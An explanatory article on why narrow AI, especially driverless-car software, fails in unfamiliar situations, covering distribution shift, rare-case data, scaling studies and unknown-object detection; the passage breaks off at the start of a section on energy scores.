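# Why narrow AI fails in unfamiliar situations: driverless cars, accuracy by context, and how to test for it

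## Narrow AI, brittleness and how a driverless car works

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software built and trained for one task or a few related tasks, such as recognising faces, screening scans for tumours or driving a car. It can match or outdo people at its task, but its performance can drop sharply in circumstances that its training did not cover. Engineers call this weakness brittleness.

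*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2023), published by the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, lists nine things a judge should know about AI. The seventh is that narrow AI is brittle. Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt write that narrow AI is still weak at situational awareness, and that a driverless car may fail to identify a novel object on the road in time. A judge should therefore work out whether the matter at hand depends on situational awareness. If it does, the judge should ask how the algorithm, data and training are keyed to those circumstances, and whether the accuracy rate varies in them. A system is keyed to a circumstance, such as night driving, when its algorithm, data and training represent that circumstance and its engineers tuned it accordingly. An engineer deciding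 whether to release a software update needs the same answers.

*Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart's chapter in the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), repeats the passage almost word for word but classifies current AI differently. The 2023 guide put all AI then in use in the narrow category. By 2025, chatbots were answering questions on almost anything, and Baker and Hobart placed the technology somewhere between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence, which *AI for Judges* (2021) had described as AI that moves from task to task with at least human ability. A driving system is still narrow AI because it only drives.

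The 2023 guide defines a brittle system as one that cannot adapt on its own to circumstances outside its training and "thus" lacks situational awareness. This conflates two ideas. A system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when inputs differ from those it was built or trained for. Situational awareness means following a changing scene, a task that only some systems have to do. A spam filter can be brittle without having to do this, and a driverless car can do it very well on a dry boulevard but badly in a snowstorm.

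A car trained in the United States might not cope with driving on the left in Britain, where a human driver would adapt. This example is more helpful than the guide's main one, in which a car with failed brakes must hit either a pregnant woman or a bank robber. The guide notes that the car's software would probably register both only as people in a crosswalk, but the dilemma is about which values to build in. On real roads, problems tend to start earlier, with whether the software registers a person at all and what it predicts she will do.

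### The history of the word

The term "brittle" predates the technology that judges now face. In the 1980s, much of the excitement in AI was about expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge, often as hand-written rules. John McCarthy, whom many credit with coining the term "artificial intelligence", complained that they lacked common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called them brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

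McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. Used as intended, it scored about as well as experts in bacterial disease. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. If a physician told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before. When a bacterium was missing from its rules, MYCIN replied only "unrecognized response", which at least warned the physician to look elsewhere. The cholera prescription came with no warning, because the input fitted the program's categories even though its rules didn't cover the emergency.

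In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy and described brittleness as what happens when software meets problems its builders did not foresee. They argued that people facing unforeseen problems fall back on more and more general knowledge. Their remedy was to spend a decade building a huge store of everyday facts so that programs could do the same.

With deep learning, engineers stopped writing most of the rules and instead trained neural networks, which adjust very large numbers of internal weights to fit examples. The resulting systems can still be brittle, as Mary Cummings, an engineer now at George Mason University, argued about car and medical software in *The Surprising Brittleness of AI*. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she defined an algorithm as brittle when it works only within a narrow set of assumptions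 and cannot adapt beyond them. Her road examples are lane markings half covered by snow and a traffic sign behind a branch. Human drivers handle both with what psychologists call top-down reasoning, using expectations to fill in what they can't see. In her account, machine learning works only from the bottom up, building a picture from sensor data. Engineers usually respond by collecting more pictures of half-hidden signs, but Cummings doubts how far that can go, since each new sensor or condition requires another round of data collection.

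Cummings presents this as a fundamental limit, which is probably too strong, since a network trained on enough snowy roads can learn to continue a half-buried line. But someone has to anticipate the snow and include it in the training data, which is the problem Lenat and colleagues described. Cummings (2025), in *Assessing Computer Vision Image Annotation Brittleness*, has since extended the term "brittleness" to poor labelling of the images themselves. In these later uses, the term has lost the second half of McCarthy's meaning, the failure to recognise one's own limits. That is unfortunate, because whether a brittle system stops or carries on depends on whether it recognises those limits.

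### Situational awareness in three levels

Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, set out the standard account of situational awareness in 1995 for people running complex systems, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. It has three levels, and each depends on those below it, according to the summary in IEEE's *Situational Awareness*.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a street of parked vans. Perception, the first level, means registering that a woman is standing at the kerb between two of the vans, 40 metres ahead, with her head bent over a phone. Comprehension means understanding that she is waiting to cross and has not noticed the car. Projection means predicting that she may step into the lane just as the car arrives. If perception fails, the later levels cannot make up for it. But even a system that registers a stationary pedestrian with perfect accuracy can drive on as though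 she will stay put.

The words "in time" in the judges' guide matter because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres a second and, even with hard braking on a dry road, needs roughly 14 metres to stop. To stop before reaching the woman, the car has a little under two seconds to complete all three levels and decide to brake.

The process also repeats. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) describes a version of Endsley's model in which the three levels lead to a decision and then an action, which changes the scene and so feeds back into perception. For example, if the car slows, the woman may look up and take the slowing as an invitation to cross.

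When applied to software, the levels describe functions that a system has to perform, and they imply nothing about whether it is conscious. In writing on language models, "situational awareness" instead means a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as whether it is being tested.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within set limits. Baker and colleagues summarise how it works in two steps. Sensors feed in data, and software computes the best outcome from probabilities and from what its makers have programmed it to handle. Engineers usually divide the work into more steps, as the example of the woman at the kerb shows.

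Cameras record her as a patch of pixels. Radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, may return a faint echo, and lidar, which does something similar with laser pulses, a scatter of points in three dimensions. The vans hide part of her from all of them. Many systems also carry a detailed map, made in advance, and match the sensor data against it to fix the car's position. The map shows where the kerb runs, so the software can place her on the pavement and not in the lane. (If a road crew moved the lane last night, the map is wrong.)

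Next, a detection neural network marks out the patch and assigns it a category, typically from a closed label set, which is a fixed list such as car, cyclist, pedestrian and traffic cone. Tracking then links the detections from one moment to the next into a single object with a position and a speed. From that history, a prediction module produces several possible futures and gives each a probability, perhaps 80 per cent that she stays where she is and 20 per cent that she steps out. The planner compares paths the car could take, weighing collision risk against traffic law and progress, and picks one that slows the car down and leaves her more room. Control turns the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure. The cycle repeats many times a second.

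In this chain, detection and tracking correspond to perception in Endsley's levels, and prediction corresponds to projection, but no stage is devoted to comprehension. The most important fact in the scene is probably that the woman has not noticed the car. That fact reaches the planner only if engineers have made it an attribute of the detection, or if the prediction network has learned to use her posture.

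Engineers call this design modular. Each stage passes on only the kinds of information the next stage is built to accept, so an early mistake carries through to later stages. However, an investigator can read the logs and find the stage that went wrong. The main alternative, often called end-to-end, is a single network that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into driving commands or a short planned path. Training adjusts the entire network at once, commonly to imitate recorded human driving. The network doesn't have to label the woman before reacting to her, so a detail like her bent head is more likely to affect the braking. But if the car hits her, it is much harder to tell whether the network failed to detect her or wrongly predicted what she would do. That also makes it harder to answer the judges' first question, how the system is keyed to a circumstance. Many designs fall between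 the two, with recognisable stages that engineers train together.

An ADS also differs from driver assistance, which steers, brakes or does both while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot, which was involved in several of the fatal crashes that Cummings discusses, is driver assistance. A good safety record for driver assistance may owe a great deal to the human, because no crash is recorded when an attentive driver brakes for a pedestrian the software missed.

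### Limits, rare cases and errors

The "set limits" of an ADS are called its operational design domain (ODD), the range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. An ODD might be city streets below 70 km/h without snow. When an ADS cannot continue its trip, it should bring the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. The American car on British roads is outside its ODD, and its operator can choose not to send it there. A mattress lying in the lane on a sunny afternoon is harder to rule out, because every condition listed in the ODD still holds.

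An edge case is a rare or unusual situation that the system must handle. People can disagree about what counts as rare, since a pedestrian stepping out between vans is an everyday event in a city but very unusual on a motorway. The long tail is the very large number of kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. If there are 10,000 such kinds and a car meets each of them once in a million miles on average, it will meet one of them about every hundred miles. Training data may hold few or no examples of a given kind, which is one source of distribution shift, the difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the road.

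Failures come in two basic forms. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the woman is there and the detector reports nothing. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when it reports a pedestrian who is really a figure on a poster, and the car may brake hard for no reason with traffic close behind. The error rate is the share of results that are wrong in either way. (The 2023 guide called this the "variance rate"; Baker and Hobart switched to the usual term.)

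The balance between misses and false alarms depends partly on the threshold set for the confidence score, a number the network gives each detection that estimates how likely it is to be correct. If the software ignores every detection that scores below 0.5, the planner receives no information about a half-hidden woman who scores 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would include her, but it would also let through more false alarms, such as people pictured on posters.

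An accuracy rate measures how often a system is right over many searches, while a confidence score belongs to a single output. The judges' guide by Baker and colleagues confuses the two. It reports that the FBI's face-search software was accurate 86 per cent of the time when it returned at least fifty candidates, then restates this as 86 per cent confidence that the right face is among the fifty. A confidence score of 0.86 can be read as an 86 per cent success rate only if someone has checked that outputs with that score are right 86 per cent of the time. Even then, a check made on familiar images does not guarantee the same agreement on unfamiliar ones.

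Averages can also hide failures in rare situations. Suppose a detector meets 10,000 pedestrians in a test, 9,900 of them by day and 100 at night beside roadworks, and misses ten in each group. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise that it finds 99.8 per cent of pedestrians. But its context accuracy, which is its accuracy in one stated circumstance, is only 90 per cent at night beside roadworks.

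## How training fits a system to some circumstances and not others

An average can hide a weak spot, as it did for the pedestrian detector at night beside roadworks. Such weak spots arise in large part because training also optimizes an average.

### What training minimises

Engineers start from a collection of examples. Each pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with the answer y that they want from the system, such as a box around every pedestrian. The network f computes its own answer, f(x), and a loss function ℓ turns the difference between the two answers into a number, which is zero for a perfect match and grows with the error. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

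average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The training software takes a small batch of examples, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the loss on that batch, changes all the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. An example can influence the finished network only through its contribution to the loss, so a situation that nobody recorded has no influence.

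To check the result, engineers measure the loss on held-out examples, which they kept back from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe what this check is worth. If the held-out examples are a random draw from the same source as the training examples, known as the training distribution P, then their average loss estimates the expected loss on all future inputs from P:

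expected loss = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the average loss on inputs from P. On inputs from another distribution Q, the average loss could be almost anything unless Q resembles P in the ways that affect the loss. Roads do resemble one another, which is why a driverless car can handle a street it has never driven on, but we can't use the formula to predict how far that resemblance extends.

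### How the road can differ from the data

Engineers classify distribution shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer for each stays the same. If a car trained in sunny Phoenix moves to Minneapolis in January, it should still classify a person in a parka as a pedestrian, but its images will look different from those in its training data. In label shift, the mix of answers changes. Suppose cyclists were one in a hundred road users in training but are one in three in the new city. A network that learned to classify unclear shapes as pedestrians, because that was usually correct, will now be wrong much more often. In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City generally forbids it, so more pictures of red lights in Phoenix would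 not teach a car the New York rule.

A driving system can also cause a shift through its own actions. Suppose it learned by imitating human drivers, who mostly keep to the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes the car half a metre to the left, where the camera view resembles little in its training data, so the next error is likely to be larger. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) partly blame this effect for their models' disappointing results in a simulator.

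Training data can miss rare situations even when there is no shift. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman compares collecting driving data with recording the results of a million lottery tickets. The record will almost certainly not include the jackpot, even though the jackpot is part of the same lottery. Driving data can miss oil on an otherwise dry road in the same way, as well as unusual combinations of ordinary things. A pole, a person and a stop sign are all common in training data. If the pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign. Koopman therefore defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it may be on the road.

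### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues showed that two networks with the same design, training data and test score often fail in different circumstances. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights. On the standard test, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a very poor predictor of its score on the pixelated pictures.

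D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many different networks look equally good on the data and the test, and training returns one of them more or less by accident. It differs from a flaw in the data itself, such as a misleading shortcut, because every copy would tend to learn that flaw. Using a larger network and more data helped only in part. A larger classifier, first trained on a far bigger collection of pictures, averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated images, but its copies still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images, against 0.1 on the standard test.

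A driverless car's test result therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested. If the manufacturer adds some clips and retrains, the new network may match the old one on the standard test but behave differently in fog. Direct evidence from driving is more limited. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on end-to-end driving models, reports that collision rates varied considerably between repeated training runs, though each of its curves is based on only two runs. Because of that noise, it compares models mainly by how far their planned paths are from the human driver's. This is reasonable for ranking designs, but it gives less weight to collision rates, which a safety assessor would most want to know.

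### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose one situation makes up 0.03 per cent of the frames in a dataset, or 300 in a million. A model that fails on all of them and is right on the rest is 99.97 per cent accurate.

Rare frames have a similarly small effect on training. Suppose the average loss is 0.05 on ordinary frames and 5 on rare ones, which make up 0.03 per cent of the data. The rare frames then add 0.0003 × 5 = 0.0015 to the overall average. Eliminating that loss entirely would lower the average no more than cutting the loss on ordinary frames by 3 per cent. In batches of 512 randomly chosen frames, about six in seven contain no rare frames, so most training steps adjust the weights without any examples of the rare situation.

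The network can still learn rare cases. As it gets better at the ordinary frames, their loss shrinks and the rare frames account for more of what remains. A big enough network can eventually fit nearly every example it has. But at ten frames a second, 300 frames are only half a minute of video, perhaps of one encounter with one road crew. A network can fit those frames perfectly without learning much about road crews in general.

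The figure of 0.03 per cent comes from Waymo, the sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult and unusual situations. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 searched. This total includes roadworks, animals, debris, cyclists losing control and much else, so any single kind of event is rarer still. It also leaves out any situations the rules were not written to find.

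### Choices that key a system to its circumstances

The judges' first question, how a system is keyed to its circumstances, turns largely on decisions that engineers make before training starts.

Developers decide where and when to collect data. Naumann and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA used more than 8,000 hours of driving from over ten countries, a broad collection by most standards. About 9 per cent was at night, 5 per cent on snow or ice and 4 per cent on rural roads. If these conditions occurred independently of one another, the dataset would hold some 37 hours of snowy nights and about an hour and a half of snowy nights on rural roads. The team kept the same proportions in its test data, as is standard practice, so the test score, like the training, gives little weight to snowy rural roads at night.

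Omissions from training data can have odd effects. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, which road workers wear so that drivers will see them. This was apparently because the system's training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

Engineers also decide which categories annotators may use. Among five public driving datasets that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, compared, the number of object types ranged from 4 to 23. With only four types, an annotator who meets a man on a mobility scooter has to force him into a category that doesn't fit or leave him unlabelled. If he stays unlabelled, training counts him as background, and the loss falls when the network reports nothing there. (A network can also attach a wrong label to such an object with high confidence.)

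Annotators need a rule for labelling ambiguous objects, such as a woman pushing a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. The label affects the prediction of her movement, since cyclists move faster. If annotators disagree, the network learns to split its probability between the two labels. The poor labelling that Cummings warns about is hard to avoid in cases like this.

Finally, engineers can change how much each example counts. If they multiply the loss on the 0.03 per cent of rare frames by 100, those frames carry about as much weight as if they made up 3 per cent of the data. However, the network then trains repeatedly on the same few clips and may memorise them. It is also likely to raise more false alarms, for example by reporting roadworks where someone has left a single cone by the kerb. Engineers choosing the weight are therefore deciding how many needless slowdowns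 to accept for each crash avoided.

### From Germany to the United States

Sometimes training data fit a system to a circumstance that nobody had thought about. Wang and colleagues used KITTI, a public dataset recorded around the German city of Karlsruhe in clear weather and daylight, to train a detector that finds cars in lidar data. They then tested it on Waymo's data from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, and counted a detection as correct only if the predicted three-dimensional box and the true one overlapped by more than 70 per cent. On nearby cars in plain view, the detector trained on KITTI scored 11.9, while the same design trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3.

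The detector had found most of the cars but drawn boxes of the wrong size around them. When the team relaxed the overlap requirement in tests on the German data, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the local one. Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so a detector has to estimate the rest from the cars it was trained on, and typical cars differed between countries. Germany's best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, about four metres long, while America's was the Ford F-Series pickup, at about five. When the team gave each detected car its true dimensions and changed nothing else, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

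True dimensions are not available on the road, so Wang and colleagues tried corrections that an engineer could use. One added the average size difference to every predicted box. Another resized the cars in the training scenes, along with their lidar points, to match the new country's average, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. A third trained it further on ten labelled scenes from the new country.

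| Preparation of the detector | German-trained, tested on US data | US-trained, tested on German data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Average size difference added to each box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Further training on resized cars | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Further training on ten local scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Trained on local data from the start | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Adding a constant worked badly because it overcorrected boxes that the detector had already adjusted a little in response to the lidar data. The results in the right-hand column are more surprising. Waymo's data included rain and night driving, which KITTI's did not, yet a detector trained on Waymo's data did just as badly in fair German weather because the data lacked variety in cars.

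The experiment is six years old and its training sets were tiny by today's standards, so its numbers are not a good estimate of how a current robotaxi would fare abroad. The encouraging result is probably less dated. Engineers closed more than half of the gap with average car sizes or ten labelled scenes, but only after they had found the cause.

More recent work suggests that place still matters, even within one dataset. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares end-to-end driving models trained on two splits of the same dataset. In the original split, some test places also appear in training drives, while the other split divides the data by geography. One model, DiffusionDrive, had a driving score about 6 points higher when trained on the original split. The advantage was 6.9 points at places that had a training drive and only 0.7 points elsewhere, which is too small to distinguish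 from zero. A second model, LTF, scored lower with the original split at places without a training drive. Part of a high score therefore reflects familiarity with particular streets, and a company may lose that part when it enters a new city. Naumann and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their training and test regions entirely separate.

### Finding rare cases and making them

If rare cases contribute too little to training, one remedy is to supply more of them. The head of the robotaxi company Motional said at the CES 2026 trade show that less than 1 per cent of the data from its fleet was helpful, according to the business newsletter Tech Brew. The company has built a machine-learning tool to search for the helpful data.

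*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search through Motional's logs. Software cut the recordings into 30-second clips, and a general-purpose vision-language model rated each one for difficulty from 1 to 10. Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72 per cent of them as valid rare scenarios. The final dataset has 20,000 clips and about 105 hours of driving.

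The search was right about 81.72 per cent of what it picked, but that figure doesn't include the rare events it missed, whose number is harder to measure and matters more. Under the selection rules, an unusual object counted only if the car changed its behaviour in response, for example by braking, so a hazard that the car wrongly ignored could be left out. Annotators also excluded cases that remained ambiguous after review, which made the labels cleaner but removed some of the scenes that confuse even experts.

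*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenarios to the training data improved driving models more than adding random ones. Xu and colleagues measured a smaller effect. Their dataset contains 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, about half of them for training. To grade a model, human raters score three possible paths through each scene from 0 to 10. The model receives the score of the path it matches, with a deduction if it strays and a minimum of 4. Training on the rare clips raised a baseline model's score from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding more cameras raised it to 7.30. The experiment was mainly meant to check the scoring method and used only about two thousand training clips, so it is weak evidence either way about whether seeking out rare examples helps. The model also never drove during the test, so the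 results cannot show whether the improvement would prevent a crash.

Engineers can also create examples of rare situations. In a conventional simulator, they build each scene by hand. Generative world models, which have learned from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, can produce realistic footage from a short prompt or an existing clip. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to turn ordinary dash-cam videos into training data. Dash cams record many strange events, but only from the front, while driving models usually take input from several cameras. The software works out how the car moved, then generates the five missing side and rear views to match.

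Liu and colleagues tested the result on Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model, in a closed-loop simulator, where the model's actions change the situations it encounters next. The scenes included complex intersections, cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones.

| Additional training | Driving score | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random ordinary examples | 0.716 | 11.1% |
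| Ordinary examples plus generated rare footage | 0.748 | 0% |
| Ordinary examples plus real multi-camera rare footage | 0.764 | 0% |

The generated footage brought about two-thirds of the benefit of real footage, a good result for material that anyone can collect cheaply. But most of the improvement over the original model came from the ordinary examples. The percentages also suggest that the test had only about 18 scenes, so the drop in the collision rate from 11.1 per cent to zero would mean two fewer collisions. Adding clips from Waymo's rare-event dataset as well did not improve the score further, and one collision seems to have come back.

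Generated data also have a more basic limit, because someone must film or imagine a strange event before software can generate more examples of it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that the behaviour models used to simulate traffic often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they under-represent extreme behaviour. A car trained in such traffic may be poorly prepared for drivers who behave in extreme ways.

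### Will more data be enough?

The optimistic view is that these remedies are refinements, and that driving systems will keep improving as companies add data and computing power. The best evidence for it comes from Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study that used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The team trained 84 models of different sizes to predict how road users would move. The loss fell steadily as training compute C grew, close to the curve

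L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

Here b is negative and L∞ is a floor on the loss, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above that floor. Larger models also had fewer failures in closed-loop simulation. The team defined a failure as a collision or as progress much faster or slower than a human driver's.

This result is important because engineers had long doubted that better predictions would lead to better driving, but it is less informative about unfamiliar situations. The models received a list of road users, lanes and traffic lights from a separate perception system. If that system misses a fallen ladder, none of the 84 models can react to it, and the study would not detect the failure. Baniodeh and colleagues also note that most of the data is uneventful driving, such as going straight. They found that the best driving model for a given compute budget is about 50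 times smaller than the best language model and needs far more examples, possibly because unusual driving is so rare in the data.

Some of the floor must come from real unpredictability, since no model can predict with certainty which way a pedestrian will turn. But the team suspects that most of it comes from limited and overlapping data and sparse scene descriptions, all of which engineers could improve.

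Naumann and colleagues' NVIDIA study is less encouraging. The team trained models to plan a path directly from camera images, and measured error as the distance between the planned position three seconds ahead and the human driver's. With 8,192 hours of data, reducing the error by a further 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, and by 5 per cent about 273,000. The figures are so large because the fitted curve levels off only about 6.6 per cent below the error already reached. That limit depended partly on the model, and a larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

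The simulator results are more worrying. On two quiet highway routes, the distance the models drove before leaving the road stopped increasing after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre. Neither altered images nor a larger planning module helped. This seems to contradict Waymo's finding, but the experiments were very different. NVIDIA's models had to interpret artificial images and produced a single path, whereas Waymo's received clean inputs and chose among 128 candidate paths. A cautious conclusion is that more data can improve actual driving, but not for every design.

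Koopman's objection is that better averages miss the point. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued against relying on a cycle of driving, failing and fixing, because the world may hold too many rare surprises for the cycle ever to catch up. A little mathematics shows when he would be right. Let λᵢ be the number of times per mile that a car meets situation i. Suppose a company fixes each situation after meeting it once. The chance that situation i has not yet come up after M miles is e^(−λᵢM), so the rate of new surprises is

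surprises per mile = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢM)

In the earlier example, there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each met once in a million miles. The fleet meets a new kind every 100 miles at the start, but only about once in 2.2 million miles after it has driven ten million, because by then it has seen almost all of them. If there are also 100,000 kinds that each occur once in ten million miles and a million kinds that each occur once in a hundred million, the fleet starts with a surprise every 33 miles and still meets one every 79 after the same ten million miles. This second case has a heavy tail, meaning that the rare situations are so numerous that together they come up at least as often as the common ones.

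Heavy tails and scaling laws are compatible. If there are always rarer groups, but they have somewhat less total weight than the more common ones, the rate of surprises falls as a power of the miles driven, much like the loss in Waymo's study. Both sides would then be describing the same curve, but disagreeing about how steep it is and how many surprises the public will accept.

Chen and colleagues found that a power law describes the variation in both human and automated driving, especially at the extremes. This gives Koopman some support, since extreme behaviour is much more common under a power law than under a bell curve. But the finding concerns how far behaviour strays from the norm and doesn't directly show how many kinds of situation exist.

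There is evidence for both sides. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes his own 2016 warning that driverless cars did well in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow and rain. By 2023, he conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem, as the scaling argument predicts for conditions that engineers can name and record. But a driverless car had got stuck in concrete that same week, which supports the other side.

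Koopman's definition of an edge case also weakens his argument. He defines any mistake by a driverless car, equipment faults aside, as a sign that the car met an edge case. By that definition, edge cases will persist as long as cars make mistakes, and no evidence could show otherwise. The claim about heavy tails is worth testing only if someone sorts situations into kinds independently of whether the car failed.

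The formula's weakest assumption is that each fix covers exactly one kind of situation. A fix may not work at all. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. A fix may also cover many kinds of situation at once. Ed Olson, the head of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that collecting edge cases one by one doesn't work because new ones always turn up. He thinks the solution is a system that can reason about situations it has never seen, as a newly licensed teenager does. If he is right, the number of rare situations matters much less.

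Koopman grants that developers don't need to catch every edge case, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it can happen at all. That is an experienced engineer's judgement. To calculate it, we would need to know how many failures of a new kind a fleet has per million miles, and how quickly that number falls as its training data grow. Neither Koopman's essay nor Waymo's scaling study gives these figures.

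## Objects the system has never seen

Some long-tail surprises are objects lying in the road. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures showing that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year on US roads between 2011 and 2014. Ladders, mattresses and shredded tyres end up in traffic lanes, and no list of categories could cover every object that might.

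### An armchair in the lane

If an armchair falls off a van into the lane ahead, a driverless car can miss it at several stages. In a common two-stage camera detector, a first network proposes candidate regions, which are boxes that seem to contain an object. It learned to do this from labelled people and vehicles, so it may not propose a box around an armchair, and then the later stages have nothing to process. If it does propose one, a second network scores the box for each category in the closed label set and usually for "background", meaning nothing of interest. Software converts the scores into probabilities and drops the box if its best category falls below the confidence threshold. Tracking then commonly requires matching detections in several frames to confirm an object, so a box that flickers in and out may never reach the planner.

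*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) uses the 19 categories typical of driving research: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. None of these is right for an armchair. The paper adds an "anomaly" category for testing, but a network trained only on the 19 cannot output that label.

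The system may force the armchair into a category it knows. Nekrasov and colleagues show a lidar network labelling a chair on the road as "other vehicle" with high certainty, and *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a camera network confidently labelling a tiger as a person. Or the system may discard the armchair as background. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar network labelling an armchair on the road as part of the road. The system could discard the unlabelled man on the mobility scooter as background in the same way.

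Discarding the object is usually worse than mistaking it for something else. A car will run into the armchair if its software labels it road surface. If the software labels it a stationary vehicle, the car will correctly brake or steer around it, although it may also wait for the armchair to move.

### How an unknown object becomes 94 per cent "car"

Most classifiers turn their raw scores z into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For category k out of K,

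p(k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the network gives the armchair scores of 4 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 93.6 per cent for car, 4.7 per cent for pedestrian and 1.7 per cent for cyclist. These have to add up to 100 per cent, even if the object is none of the three. The 93.6 per cent is the probability of a car given that the object belongs to one of the three classes, which the armchair does not.

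Adding a background category doesn't solve the problem. If background scores 5, its probability is 72 per cent and the car's falls to 26 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5, the software drops the box, so it no longer detects the armchair it had confidently labelled a car.

Networks tend to be overconfident about objects they have never seen, as Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. Part of the reason is that many networks are made of linear pieces. Far enough from the training data, their scores and the gaps between them typically keep growing in proportion to distance. For example, a toy network might have one feature, x, which lies between 0 and 3 in all the training images, a car score of 2x and a pedestrian score of x. The probability of "car" is 73 per cent at x = 1 and 95 per cent at x = 3. If the armchair happens to produce x = 10, the probability is 99.995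 per cent, and training included no examples at that value to lower it.

An object's surroundings can also mislead a network. Nekrasov and colleagues found that unfamiliar objects often appeared in familiar settings, which led their lidar networks to confidently give the objects ordinary labels. A bulky object in a traffic lane is nearly always a vehicle, so a network that has learned this pattern will label a chair there as a vehicle.

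### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Researchers have therefore looked for better signals that an object is unknown. Each method computes a score and flags the object if the score passes a threshold. (What the car should do with a flag, such as stop, is a separate problem.)

The simplest score uses maximum softmax probability:

unfamiliarity = 1 − max p(k)

For the armchair, this is 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, which is a weak warning. Entropy, −Σ p(k) log p(k), is a similar measure that is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. Both share a weakness of softmax, which depends only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 14, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, although the first set may come from an obvious car and the second from a shape that barely resembles any of the classes.

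The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away:

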